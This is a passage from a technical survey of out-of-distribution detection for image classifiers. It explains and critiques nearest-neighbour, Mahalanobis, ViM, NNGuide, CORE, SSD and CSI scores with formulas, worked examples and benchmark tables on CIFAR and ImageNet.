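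*Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (2024) replaces the stored features with a small learned dictionary of vectors that represent the training data. On CLINIC-150, a set of short requests to a digital assistant, one version was 11 times faster than searching all the training examples. This approach is intermediate between the two detectors, since a dictionary with one entry per class would be much like a set of class means.

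### Results on CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and tested it on five OOD sets. The table gives the FPR95 on each. LSUN, iSUN and Places all contain photographs of scenes.

| OOD set | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 9.24% | 27.97% |
| iSUN | 6.02% | 24.68% |
| Textures | 23.21% | 26.74% |
| LSUN | 67.73% | 18.50% |
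| Places | 83.50% | 47.84% |
| Average | 37.94% | 29.15% |

The nearest-neighbour detector has a better average than the Mahalanobis distance, which does better on three of the five sets but fails badly on the other two. The nearest-neighbour detector performs more consistently across the sets, which matters if nobody knows what kind of outlier to expect. On the same network, Energy averaged 38.02% and MSP 57.67%.

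Supervised contrastive training lowered the average FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour method to 11.07%, compared with 16.52% for SSD+, which applies a Mahalanobis distance to features from the same network. The nearest-neighbour method also did better with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, a much harder test, at 38.83% against 45.50%. Several older outlier detectors did far worse on the contrastive features, the best of them averaging 37.26%, so good features don't fully explain the nearest-neighbour result.

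### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and four OOD sets: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. The FPR95 values in the first four rows come from ordinary training, and those in the last two come from supervised contrastive training.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.99% | 70.83% | 73.99% | 68.00% | 66.95% |
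| Energy | 55.72% | 59.26% | 64.92% | 53.72% | 58.41% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.00% | 98.50% | 98.40% | 55.80% | 87.43% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.77% | 68.88% | 78.15% | 10.90% | 54.68% |
| SSD+ | 57.16% | 78.23% | 81.19% | 36.37% | 63.24% |
| Nearest neighbour, contrastive | 30.18% | 48.99% | 59.15% | 15.55% | 38.47% |

(The four values for the ordinary nearest-neighbour detector actually average 54.43%, slightly less than the printed figure.)

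With ordinary training, the nearest-neighbour detector has the lowest average of the four only because of textures. The energy score does better on each of the other three sets, and it stores nothing. Without textures, the averages would be 60.0% for energy, 66.6% for MSP and 68.9% for the nearest-neighbour detector. Energy also has a higher average AUROC over all four sets than the nearest-neighbour detector, 86.17% against 84.37%. Photographs of textures mostly show surfaces without a distinct object, so their features may point in directions that few training images share. Plants and scenes look more like ImageNet photographs, and some Places images may contain ImageNet objects.

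With contrastive training, the nearest-neighbour detector improves by about 30 points on iNaturalist and about 20 on SUN and Places, but does slightly worse on textures. The loss probably helps by drawing each class into a tight group, which leaves more empty space for OOD inputs. The contrastive network is also a better classifier, with 79.1% accuracy against 75.1%, so the loss may not be responsible for the entire gain. A user with an ordinary network would have to retrain it to get this improvement, and the detector would then no longer be purely post-hoc.

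The large lead over SSD+ is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the Gaussian assumption, which they expect to fit worse as the number of classes grows. But on the supervised contrastive ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested, nearest neighbours did slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features, with an average FPR95 of 47.0% against 44.5%. SSD+ also normalises its features, so normalisation alone can't explain its poor result. The two studies may differ in their test images and in how they estimate the covariance.

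The results on ordinary networks conflict as well. On Müller and Hein's ordinarily trained ResNet-50, nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 67.8% and the plain Mahalanobis distance had 49.5%, whereas Sun and colleagues found nearest neighbours better. On a ViT-B/16, Sun and colleagues report that nearest neighbours performed best on all four sets, but their 7.30% on iNaturalist is worse than the 2.12% that Wang and colleagues got with the Mahalanobis distance on their own ViT-B/16. Dropping the Gaussian assumption clearly helps on some networks, but these comparisons don't show that it helps in general.

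### When is the nearest-neighbour rule optimal?

Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the method. They compare it with a Bayes classifier, which computes the probability that an input is ID and accepts the input if that probability is at least some value β. No other rule makes fewer errors when β is one half and the probabilities are correct. If a share ε of all inputs is OOD, and p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD features at the point z, Bayes' rule gives

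P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / ((1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)).

The detector knows neither density, but the stored features provide an estimate of p_in. A ball around z with radius r_k contains k of the n stored features. Dividing this share, k/n, by the size of the ball gives

p_in(z) ≈ k / (c n r_k^(m−1)),

where m is the number of feature values and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because normalised features all lie on the surface of a sphere. A short distance to the k-th neighbour therefore means a high density.

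For p_out there are no data, so Sun and colleagues assume that OOD features are spread evenly outside the dense region of the ID data. The density p_out is then a constant c₀ wherever p_in is low, and zero elsewhere. Putting both densities into Bayes' rule, the classifier accepts an input when

p_in(z) ≥ β ε c₀ / ((1 − β)(1 − ε)).

If 10% of inputs are OOD and β is one half, the right-hand side is c₀/9. Since the estimate of p_in falls as r_k grows, requiring a minimum density is the same as setting a maximum distance. With a suitable threshold, the nearest-neighbour detector therefore makes exactly the same decisions as the Bayes classifier built from these estimates, which is the theorem's result.

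The result depends on how good the estimates are. According to the error bound in the proof, the estimate of p_in improves as two terms shrink, (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) and 1/√k. For ImageNet, with k = 1,000 and m = 2,048, the second term is 0.03 but the first is 0.997. Lowering the first to 0.5 would require k/n to be about 10⁻⁶¹⁶, which no dataset could provide, so the bound guarantees little in practice. The distance can still work well, because real features vary mainly along far fewer than 2,048 directions and detection requires only the order of the densities.

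### Are outliers spread evenly?

The assumption that OOD features are spread evenly over the unit sphere is easier to check, and it does not fit the results. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular training feature, at a distance of about 1.41. If the assumption held, nearly all OOD features would be this far from the training data and easy to catch. But on the ordinary ImageNet network, the detector accepted 11% of the textures and 78% of the Places images at the same threshold. Real OOD features gather in particular regions, some of which are close to the training data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets only approximate the universal outliers of the theorem.

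The nearest-neighbour rule can rank inputs wrongly when OOD features gather near ID data, even if it estimates p_in perfectly. For example, a dog classifier's training set might contain many huskies and few photographs of a rare breed, while half of all inputs are OOD. The OOD inputs include wolves, whose features lie among those of the huskies.

| Region | p_in | p_out | Probability of ID |
|---|---|---|---|
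| Huskies | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Rare breed | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |

Inputs in the husky region get a lower outlier score than inputs near the rare breed because the training data is denser there, yet most of them are wolves. A Bayes classifier would flag the inputs in the husky region and accept those near the rare breed, because it uses the ratio of the training density to the outlier density. The nearest-neighbour distance estimates only the training density.

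Whether OOD inputs are "evenly spread" also depends on the features. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, study how invertible functions, which lose no information, change the density of data. Suppose one network gives OOD inputs values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another network outputs the squares of those values. Half of the original values are below 0.5, so half of the squares are below 0.25, and the OOD inputs crowd towards zero. Both networks carry the same information, but the theorem's assumption can hold for only one of them. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, some invertible function can even spread the ID data perfectly evenly, which leaves no dense region for a density score to use.

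An invertible transformation of the features does not change the Bayes classifier's decisions, because it multiplies p_in and p_out by the same factor at each point and leaves their ratio unchanged. The nearest-neighbour rule matches those decisions only if the backbone makes p_out constant, which neither ordinary nor contrastive training is designed to do.

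## How does virtual-logit matching combine features and class scores?

The Gaussian and nearest-neighbour detectors use features but not the classifier's weights, whereas MSP and energy use only the logits those weights produce. Wang and colleagues found that each kind of score detects outliers that the other misses. On BiT, with ImageNet-1K as the ID set, a purely feature-based score reached an AUROC of 97.7% on photographs of textures, while the best score based on logits or probabilities reached 86.9%. On the plants of iNaturalist, the feature score reached 76.8%, while the best logit or probability score reached 93.0%. Wang and colleagues therefore designed virtual-logit matching (ViM) to use both features and logits.

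### Changes that the class weights cancel

Every value in a feature can change without changing any logit. Suppose a feature has three values and the network has two classes, with weights (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The feature (3, 1, 1) gives the logits 4 and 2. The vector (1, 1, −1) has a weighted sum of zero for both classes, so adding ten times this vector to the feature gives (13, 11, −9), which has the same logits. The vectors whose weighted sum is zero for every class make up the null space of the weights.

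Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that a null-space vector can be any length without affecting the output. They show an image covered in such noise, which any person would reject but the network can't distinguish from the original. Their measure, NuSA, is the length of the part of the feature that the weights use, divided by the length of the whole feature. A low value suggests an outlier. The ratio is 0.85 for (3, 1, 1) and 0.15 for (13, 11, −9). They also added the ratio to the training loss of small networks. Their method outperformed several standard outlier detectors, but not nearest neighbours, in a test with five CIFAR-10 classes as known and five as unknown. The angle score that reached 95.5% on textures in Wang and colleagues' tests is the same ratio, computed on BiT without retraining.

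A ViT-B/16 has fewer feature values than classes, so its null space can contain only the zero vector. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) argues that MSP still loses almost everything on this network, because a small change in 767 of the 768 dimensions leaves the top probability unchanged to a first approximation. The same is true of any smooth score that turns 768 numbers into one, including a Mahalanobis distance, so the count doesn't show whether the lost directions help to detect outliers.

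### The residual

Wang and colleagues' feature score, called Residual, replaces the null space with directions taken from the training data. They collect the training features, find the D directions along which these are largest on average, and call the space they span the principal space. The score is the length of whatever part of a new feature lies outside it:

Residual(x) = ‖x − (projection of x onto the principal space)‖.

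Residual works even where the null space is empty, since the user chooses D. It gives the top D directions no weight and all the others equal weight, whereas the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction. On BiT, Residual did better than NuSA on both textures and iNaturalist.

The residual's weakness is that it contains no information about the classes. An unfamiliar plant may have a small residual because it activates the same main directions as the known plants, but in a combination that fits none of them. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports such failures in a related task, where a network labels every pixel of an image. Some simple anomalies lay within the dominant ID directions, so projection alone did not separate them well. Adding an energy term improved detection.

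### From residual to virtual logit

ViM first removes the constants b from the logits. It does this by moving the origin of the feature space to a point o where every logit is zero, so that

l = Wᵀx + b = Wᵀ(x − o).

If the logits are x₁ + 2 and x₂ − 1, for example, o is (−2, 1). Subtracting o from the feature (2, 2) gives (4, 1), which are also its logits. The general formula is o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. With more classes than feature values, there may be no point where all logits are zero, and the formula then gives the point where they are closest to zero overall.

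The method then finds the principal space of the shifted training features. If X holds one shifted feature per row, the principal directions are the D eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues. The remaining eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix R, and the length of the residual is ‖Rᵀ(x − o)‖.

This length can't go straight into a softmax, because it may be on a quite different scale from the logits. If typical logits were around 10 and typical residuals around 0.1, the exponentials would drown the residual. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply it by a constant,

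α = (average largest logit) / (average residual length),

with both averages taken over training images. The product is the virtual logit, l₀ = α‖Rᵀ(x − o)‖. It joins the real logits as if it belonged to one more class, and the probability of that class is the outlier score:

ViM(x) = exp(l₀) / (exp(l₀) + exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C)).

Suppose the shifted features have four values. The first three equal the logits for dog, cat and horse, and those three directions span the principal space. The residual is then the size of the fourth value. If the largest logit averages 5 on the training images and the residual averages 2.5, α is 5/2.5 = 2.

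| Shifted feature | Virtual logit | Energy | MSP's top probability | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0, 1.5) | 3 | −4.07 | 94% | 0.26 |
| (4, 1, 0, 3) | 6 | −4.07 | 94% | 0.87 |
| (8, 1, 0, 3) | 6 | −8.00 | 99.9% | 0.12 |

The first two inputs have the same logits, so they get the same energy and MSP scores, but their ViM scores are far apart. The third input has the same residual as the second, but its large "dog" logit outweighs the residual. An OOD input that produces a very large logit can therefore still pass as in-distribution.

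The ViM score is formally a probability, but 0.5 is not a natural threshold because a typical ID input already scores close to 0.5. This happens because the choice of α makes the virtual logit about as large as the largest real logit on an average training image.

### ViM is a residual plus an energy

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(l₀) gives

ViM(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(log(exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C)) − l₀)).

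This rises whenever l₀ minus the logarithm rises, so ViM ranks inputs exactly as

α × residual − log(exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C))

does. The logarithm with its minus sign is the energy score. In the example the three values are −1.07, 1.93 and −2.00, in the same order as the ViM scores. The extra class and the softmax are a way to motivate the method, but the detector itself is a weighted sum of two older outlier scores, and what is new is the choice of weight.

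Wang and colleagues chose α to give features and logits equal importance, since they had no OOD data to justify anything else. When they multiplied α by various factors, a factor of 1 worked best overall on both BiT and ViT. Other factors improved results on some OOD sets but worsened them on others. Matching the averages does not guarantee equal influence, because if residuals hardly varied from image to image, they would hardly affect the ranking, however large their average.

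The choice of D matters less, because performance changed little over a wide range of values in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They suggest setting D to the number of classes or, if a network has fewer feature values than classes, to between a third and two-thirds of the number of feature values. They used 1,000 for BiT and 512 for ViT. *In or Out?* (2023) uses the same two values in its benchmark, and half the number of feature values for smaller networks.

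The detector adds little computation and storage. With 2,048 feature values and D = 1,000, R contains about 2.1 million numbers, or 8.6 megabytes, and each image takes about 2.1 million extra multiplications. R is roughly the size of the classifier's last layer and about a third of what the Gaussian detector stores. Fitting requires only a small set of training features. *CORE* fitted ViM on a ResNet-50 with about 13 images per class and got an AUROC of 82.4%, compared with 83.0% for the full ImageNet training set. When no training data is available, *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives the subspace from the classifier instead.

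### Results on BiT

Wang and colleagues used four OOD sets: textures, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. OpenImage-O is a varied collection they selected by hand, and ImageNet-O contains images its creators picked because they fool OOD detectors. The table gives AUROC. KL matching compares an input's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
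|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.16% | 79.80% | 87.92% | 57.12% | 77.25% |
| Energy | 84.77% | 81.09% | 84.47% | 63.59% | 78.48% |
| KL matching | 88.96% | 86.92% | 92.95% | 65.68% | 83.63% |
| Residual | 80.58% | 97.66% | 76.76% | 81.57% | 84.14% |
| ReAct | 88.94% | 90.64% | 91.45% | 67.07% | 84.53% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.10% | 97.33% | 85.70% | 80.37% | 86.62% |
| ViM | 91.54% | 98.92% | 89.30% | 83.87% | 90.91% |

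ViM did better than both energy and Residual on every set, so each of its parts contributed on this network. It also had the lowest average FPR95, at 41.5% compared with 53.3% for Mahalanobis.

On iNaturalist, ViM came third, behind KL matching and ReAct. Wang and colleagues link this to the small residuals there, which averaged 4.65, compared with 5.04 on OpenImage-O, 5.16 on ImageNet-O and 8.16 on textures. When an OOD input has a very small residual, the virtual logit adds little to the energy. But residual size can't be the whole explanation, because ViM improved on energy by 7 points on OpenImage-O and by 20 on ImageNet-O, although their residuals are nearly equal. Energy alone did far worse on ImageNet-O, which left more room for improvement.

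The gain over energy also depends heavily on the network. On *CORE*'s ResNet-50, ViM averaged 82.4%, barely above energy's 82.0%, over eight OOD sets that include all four used by Wang and colleagues. They say that ViM is limited by the quality of the original network's features because it doesn't retrain them.

### Nearest-neighbour guidance

NNGuide combines the logits with nearest neighbours instead of a residual. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, motivate it with a classifier of cats and dogs. A fox lies between the two classes, where the classifier is unsure, so a logit score detects it. A nearest-neighbour score may miss it because cats and dogs are both close by. The classifier can be very confident about an input far from all the training data, so a logit score may miss that input, but a nearest-neighbour score detects it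 because its neighbours are distant.

The method stores the features of a random 1% of the training images, together with a confidence s for each. By default this is the negative energy. For a new input x, the detector multiplies each stored image's confidence by the cosine similarity between its feature and that of x, and averages the k largest products:

G(x) = (1/k) × sum of the k largest values of sᵢ cos(xᵢ, x).

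The input's own confidence is then multiplied by this guidance term, which gives the outlier score

NNGuide(x) = −s(x) × G(x).

In an example with k = 1, the input has a confidence of 4. One stored image has a confidence of 10 and a similarity of 0.8 to the input, and another has a confidence of 5 and a similarity of 0.95. The products are 8 and 4.75, so the detector uses the first image although the second is closer. G is therefore 8, and the outlier score is −4 × 8 = −32. If both similarities were only 0.2, G would be 2 and the outlier score would be −8, which means the input is more likely to be out-of-distribution. Weighting by confidence favours training images that the network classifies confidently over odd or mislabelled ones.

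Park and colleagues used k = 10 and tested on five OOD sets: iNaturalist, SUN, Places, textures and OpenImage-O. The table gives the average FPR95 on three convolutional networks with ImageNet-1K as the ID set. MobileNet is a small network for phones and similar devices, and RegNet is a large network pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network | Energy | Nearest neighbour | ViM | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
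| ResNet-50 | 40.0% | 42.7% | 29.9% | 27.8% |
| MobileNet | 88.7% | 74.2% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| RegNet | 24.7% | 31.3% | 21.4% | 16.5% |

NNGuide's lead over ViM is clear on MobileNet and RegNet. On ResNet-50 it is small, and ViM's AUROC was slightly higher, at 93.0% against 92.9%. On CIFAR-100, NNGuide lowered energy's FPR95 only from 66.3% to 64.6%, which Park and colleagues attribute to a weaker network. ViM did much worse than energy, at 80.1%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who compared 22 scores, also found NNGuide repeatedly in the leading group on VGG-13, a plain convolutional network.

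Park and colleagues tested variants of the method on the ResNet-50. Multiplying the energy and nearest-neighbour scores gave an FPR95 of 33.5%, and adding them gave 34.0%, so even a crude combination was better than either score alone. NNGuide without the confidence weights reached 36.2%. The guidance term without the input's own energy reached 30.3%, compared with 27.8% for the full method. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better choice of neighbours, and the final multiplication lowers the FPR95 by only 2.5 points.

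### Adding or multiplying

In ViM, a given increase in the residual has the same effect on the ranking whatever the logits are, and a large enough logit can always offset it. NNGuide multiplies the confidence score by similarity, so halving the similarity halves the score, which is a larger drop for a confident input than for an unsure one.

In principle, multiplying by similarity limits overconfidence, because a similarity of zero gives a score of zero however large the logits are. Park and colleagues prove a version of this for inputs whose features, after normalisation, are at a distance of at least 2 from every stored feature. Two features of length 1 are that far apart only if they point in opposite directions, so the condition could hold only if all the stored features pointed the same way. The argument also works at a distance of 1.41, where the cosine is zero, but a ResNet's penultimate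 features contain no negative values, so their cosines rarely get near zero. On such networks, multiplication tends to limit overconfidence but doesn't guarantee it.

ViM and NNGuide also respond differently to the length of a feature. If the constants b are zero and the feature (4, 1, 0, 3) from the ViM example doubles to (8, 2, 0, 6), its residual and logits double too, and ViM's ranking value rises from 1.93 to 4.00, further towards OOD. NNGuide's cosines don't change, but the input's own confidence rises from 4.07 to 8.00, so its NNGuide score about doubles and the input looks more normal.

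When Park and colleagues applied NNGuide to ViM instead of energy, the improvement was small. They explain that ViM's residual already lowers the confidence of inputs far from the training data. Combining NNGuide with ReAct helped more. Over four OOD sets, the combination had an FPR95 of 19.7%, compared with 26.1% for ReAct with ViM and 32.7% for ReAct with energy.

### When does a second score help?

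Adding a second score helps if it is informative and tends to fail on different inputs from the first. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of 80%, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread for ID and OOD inputs. The AUROC of their sum is 88% if the scores are uncorrelated within each group, 85% if their correlation is 0.35, and 82% if it is 0.75. If the second score is pure noise with the same spread, the sum's AUROC is 72%, lower than the first score's 80%.

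*CORE* builds a detector on this reasoning. It splits the feature into a part along the weights of the predicted class and a remainder at right angles to them. For each class, it stores the average direction of this remainder over some training images, then measures the cosine between a new input's remainder and that direction. ViM uses only the length of its residual, which is the same for (3, 0) and (0, 3). If the remainders of dog photographs usually point along (1, 0), *CORE* gives (3, 0) a cosine of 1 and (0, 3) a cosine of 0. It then rescales the cosine and the negative energy to have the same mean and spread on ID data, and adds them.

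Over five networks, the energy score had an average AUROC of 80.6%, the cosine score 81.3% and their sum 84.9%. The correlation between the energy and cosine scores was 0.30 in one test and 0.40 in another, whereas the correlation between NNGuide's energy and neighbour signals was 0.75 in one of those tests. These figures fit the bell-curve calculation well. But on the ResNet-50, NNGuide's 85.9% was close to CORE's 86.7%, so the lower correlation brought little improvement there.

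*CORE* attributes the low correlation to the two parts of the feature being at right angles. This doesn't make the scores independent, because the remainder still affects the logits of all the other classes, and so the energy. *CORE* also claims that a sum flags an input if either signal is abnormal, but a strong normal signal can cancel an abnormal one. A soft minimum, which is closer to an either-or rule, did slightly worse, at 83.8%.

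For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, ViM and energy had the same average AUROC over eight OOD sets, 80.3%. ViM did better than energy on textures (86.3% to 79.4%) but worse with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set (72.0% to 79.2%). CIFAR-10 images look much like the training data, so their residuals probably carry little information, and adding them to the energy mostly adds noise. *CORE*'s own score did better than ViM on CIFAR-10, at 77.4%, but was also below energy alone.

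## Can a detector learn what is normal without labels?

Every detector so far has relied on a network trained with labelled images, even the nearest-neighbour detector, which ignores the labels of its stored features. Self-supervised training needs no labels, so it is useful when there are many images that nobody has sorted into classes. It may also produce better features for detection. A classifier only has to keep the information that distinguishes its known classes, whereas training a network to recognise individual images encourages it to keep more.

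### Training on altered copies

In SimCLR, the standard form of self-supervised contrastive learning for images, the training program makes two altered copies of each image in a batch. It crops them at random, flips some of them, shifts their colours and turns some of them grey. The network must then work out which copies belong together. For a copy i whose partner is copy j, the loss is

loss = −log( exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / sum over all k ≠ i of exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ),

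where sᵢₖ is the cosine similarity between the projection-head outputs for copies i and k, and τ is a constant called the temperature. This has the same form as the loss of an ordinary softmax classifier, with the other copies in the batch as the "classes" and the partner as the right answer. Training lowers the loss by making partners more similar and all other pairs less similar. Without labels, it pushes a photograph of a dog away from photographs of other dogs as well as from photographs of trucks.

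Suppose a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 to two unrelated copies. With a temperature of 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 2.72 and 1.22, so the partner gets a probability of 61% and the loss is 0.50. With a temperature of 0.1, the partner gets 98% and the loss is 0.02.

The temperature also determines which unrelated images the training pushes away hardest. At 0.5, the closer of the two receives 69% of the push. At 0.1, it receives 98%. A low temperature concentrates the push on the most similar images, which often show the same kind of object, and so breaks up groups that a detector might want to keep together. Sehwag and colleagues found that the choice of temperature affects outlier detection. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) used 0.5 for self-supervised training. For the supervised version of the loss, they tried 0.5 and the usually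 recommended 0.07, and 0.5 worked better.

### SSD fits one Gaussian to everything

SSD, the detector that Sehwag and colleagues built, is simple once the backbone exists. The user divides each training feature by its length, then computes a single mean μ₀ and a single covariance matrix Σ₀ for the whole training set. The outlier score of a normalised feature x̄ is its Mahalanobis distance from that mean:

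SSD score = (x̄ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x̄ − μ₀).

Apart from the normalisation, this is the background distance that Ren and colleagues subtract in their relative Mahalanobis score. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, SSD reached 69.6%, while the background distance alone reached 52.9% on Ren and colleagues' network, which was trained with labels. The networks also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the formula works much better on features learned without labels.

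SSD can fit one Gaussian to all the features, or divide them into clusters and measure the distance to the nearest one. A single cluster worked best on features from the last block of the network (its final group of layers), even though a dataset may contain ten or a hundred classes.

A plausible explanation is that contrastive training spreads images out instead of packing each class into a tight group, so a clustering algorithm has to draw boundaries where the features have no gaps. The number of clusters also changes the covariance matrix. With one cluster, the variance is large in the directions in which the classes differ, so the distance gives those directions little weight and gives the most weight to directions in which the training images hardly vary. Splitting the data removes the differences between clusters from the covariance, so an ordinary image that falls between two cluster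 centres gets a higher outlier score.

### How close does SSD come to supervised detection?

Sehwag and colleagues compared SSD with a supervised baseline. The table gives AUROC.

| ID and OOD data | SSD | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 55.3% |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 45.2% | 75.5% |

The tie on CIFAR-10 is the most impressive result, because CIFAR-100 is a hard OOD set for it and SSD used no labels. The 14-point lead on CIFAR-100 is less impressive because the baseline is weak there. In the same paper, the softmax score of an ordinary classifier trained with labels reaches 78.0% on that pair, well above SSD.

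On ImageNet-O, SSD's 45.2% is worse than guessing, so on average it ranked the outliers as more normal than the ImageNet photographs. However, this figure may not be SSD's. A table in the paper's appendix shows other ImageNet results with the SSD and supervised columns swapped, so either that table or the main one must be mislabelled. If it is the main one, the 45.2% belongs to the supervised network. That would not be very surprising, since ImageNet-O's images were chosen because they fool detectors.

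Tack and colleagues compared their own label-free detector, CSI, with other methods more widely. They trained a ResNet-18 on 30 ImageNet classes without labels and tested it on eight OOD sets, alongside a ResNet-18 trained with labels and scored with MSP. The averages are almost equal, at 89.9% for CSI and 90.1% for MSP, but the results on individual sets differ widely. CSI did better on food (89.2% against 79.8%), textures (96.9% against 90.1%) and flowers (94.7% against 89.7%). MSP did better on scenes (90.5% against 78.3%) and pets (95.0% against 85.2%). Labels evidently help with some outliers and hurt with others, although MSP is not the strongest score for a labelled network.

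### A version for known outliers

Sometimes the user has a few examples of the outliers to expect. For this case Sehwag and colleagues fit a second Gaussian, to the features of the examples, and subtract the distance from it:

few-shot score = distance from the training data − distance from the OOD examples.

An input that is far from the training data and close to the outlier examples gets the highest score. Subtracting the distance to the outlier examples brings the detector closer to a Bayes classifier, because the score then reflects estimates of both the outlier density and the training density.

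A handful of examples can't determine a covariance matrix with hundreds or thousands of rows. Sehwag and colleagues therefore enlarge the sample with altered copies of the examples and shrink the estimated matrix towards a simpler one that has an inverse. They report better detection with one to five examples from each class of the OOD set. For CIFAR-100, that means 100 to 500 images covering every OOD class in the test, so they have shown an improvement only for outliers the user has foreseen.

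### CSI learns from rotated images

Before contrastive learning became common, several self-supervised detectors used rotation prediction. They train a network to identify whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A network trained on photographs of cars learns what an upright car looks like. Its angle predictions are less confident for unfamiliar objects, and the detector uses this lower confidence as a sign of an outlier.

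CSI combines this idea with contrastive learning. SimCLR normally avoids rotation, because treating a rotated copy as a match for the original can make the features worse. Tack and colleagues instead treat the rotated copy as a different image. For example, they make two altered copies of an upright dog photograph and two of the same photograph upside down. The loss pulls together copies with the same rotation and pushes apart those with different rotations. The rotated images act as artificial outliers because they closely resemble the training data but don't belong to it.

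The test was one-class CIFAR-10, in which each of the ten classes in turn is the only normal one and the other nine are outliers. Plain SimCLR had a mean AUROC of 87.9%. Treating rotated copies of an image as matches lowered it to 76.5%, while treating them as negatives raised it to 91.6%. A network trained only to predict rotations reached 88.6%, and the full method, which adds rotation prediction to the contrastive loss, reached 94.3%.

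CSI detected unknown images better than plain SimCLR, but its features were no better for separating the known classes. When Tack and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of all ten classes, it was about as accurate with SimCLR (90.5%) as with CSI (90.2%).

Rotation suits CIFAR-10 because its photographs have a natural upright position, which textures, fabrics and aerial images usually lack. When textures were the ID data and fabrics the OOD data, CSI with rotated negatives did worse than plain SimCLR, because a rotated texture is just another normal texture. Adding random noise to the negatives instead of rotating them improved detection.

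Tack and colleagues choose an alteration by checking how easily a plain SimCLR detector can tell altered training images from the originals. For the CIFAR-10 task, rotation was the easiest of six alterations to detect, with an AUROC of 85%, and it also made the best negatives. The procedure needs no OOD data, but the user still has to think of suitable alterations to try.

Some pairs of classes scored well below the average of 94.3%. With cats as the normal class, the AUROC for dogs was only 67.0%, but with dogs as the normal class, it was 90.3% for cats. Likewise, a detector trained on trucks reached 72.3% on cars, while one trained on cars reached 95.0% on trucks. The difficulty of detecting an outlier thus depends on which class the detector has learned, as well as on how similar the two classes look.

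### Should a detector use the length of a feature?

CSI's basic score multiplies two quantities, the cosine similarity to the nearest training feature and the length of the input's own feature:

CSI score = −(largest cosine similarity to a training feature) × ‖z‖,

where z is the output of the projection head before normalisation. (The full score adds up this product over the four rotations and includes how strongly the network recognises each rotation.) This seems to contradict the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, which failed until they removed the length of the features.

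The two findings are compatible because feature length affects the two scores in opposite directions. Long features tend to lie far from the stored ones, so extra length makes an input look abnormal under an ordinary distance between raw features, whereas in CSI it makes the input look normal. ID features tend to be longer than OOD features on both the contrastive network of Sun and colleagues and the networks of Tack and colleagues, so CSI uses length in the right direction and the raw distance uses it in the wrong one. Normalising the features discards this signal.

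The earlier example with the stored features (10, 0), (6, 1) and (9, −1) shows the difference. Raw distance gave the long ID input (20, 1) a higher outlier score than the short OOD input (3, 3). The inputs' largest cosine similarities to the stored features are 0.999 and 0.814, and their lengths are 20.0 and 4.2. Their CSI scores are therefore −20.0 and −3.5, so the OOD input correctly gets the higher outlier score.

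The contrastive loss depends only on direction, so it is less obvious why ID features should grow longer. Tack and colleagues suspect that increasing length is an easy way to align two copies of an image during training. Suppose the copies have the features (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.80. If training doubles the value they share, giving (6, 1) and (6, −1), the similarity rises to 0.95, although the distance between them is still 2. Training has this effect on the kinds of images it uses, and less effect on unfamiliar ones. In their experiment with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, length separated the two sets better as training went on.

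Tack and colleagues also measured each part of the score separately. The table gives the mean AUROC on one-class tasks. The CIFAR-100 tasks use its 20 broader categories as classes, and ImageNet-30 is a set of 30 ImageNet classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 90.1% | 86.6% | 83.2% |
| Length only | 92.7% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Similarity × length | 93.3% | 88.8% | 89.3% |

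Length alone did better than similarity alone on all three, and adding similarity to it improved the result by about one point or less. Most of the information in this score therefore comes from length, which the nearest-neighbour detector discards. However, OOD features can also be the longer ones, as Müller and Hein found on many public ImageNet networks, and multiplying by length would make detection worse there.

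### Is CSI worth its extra cost?

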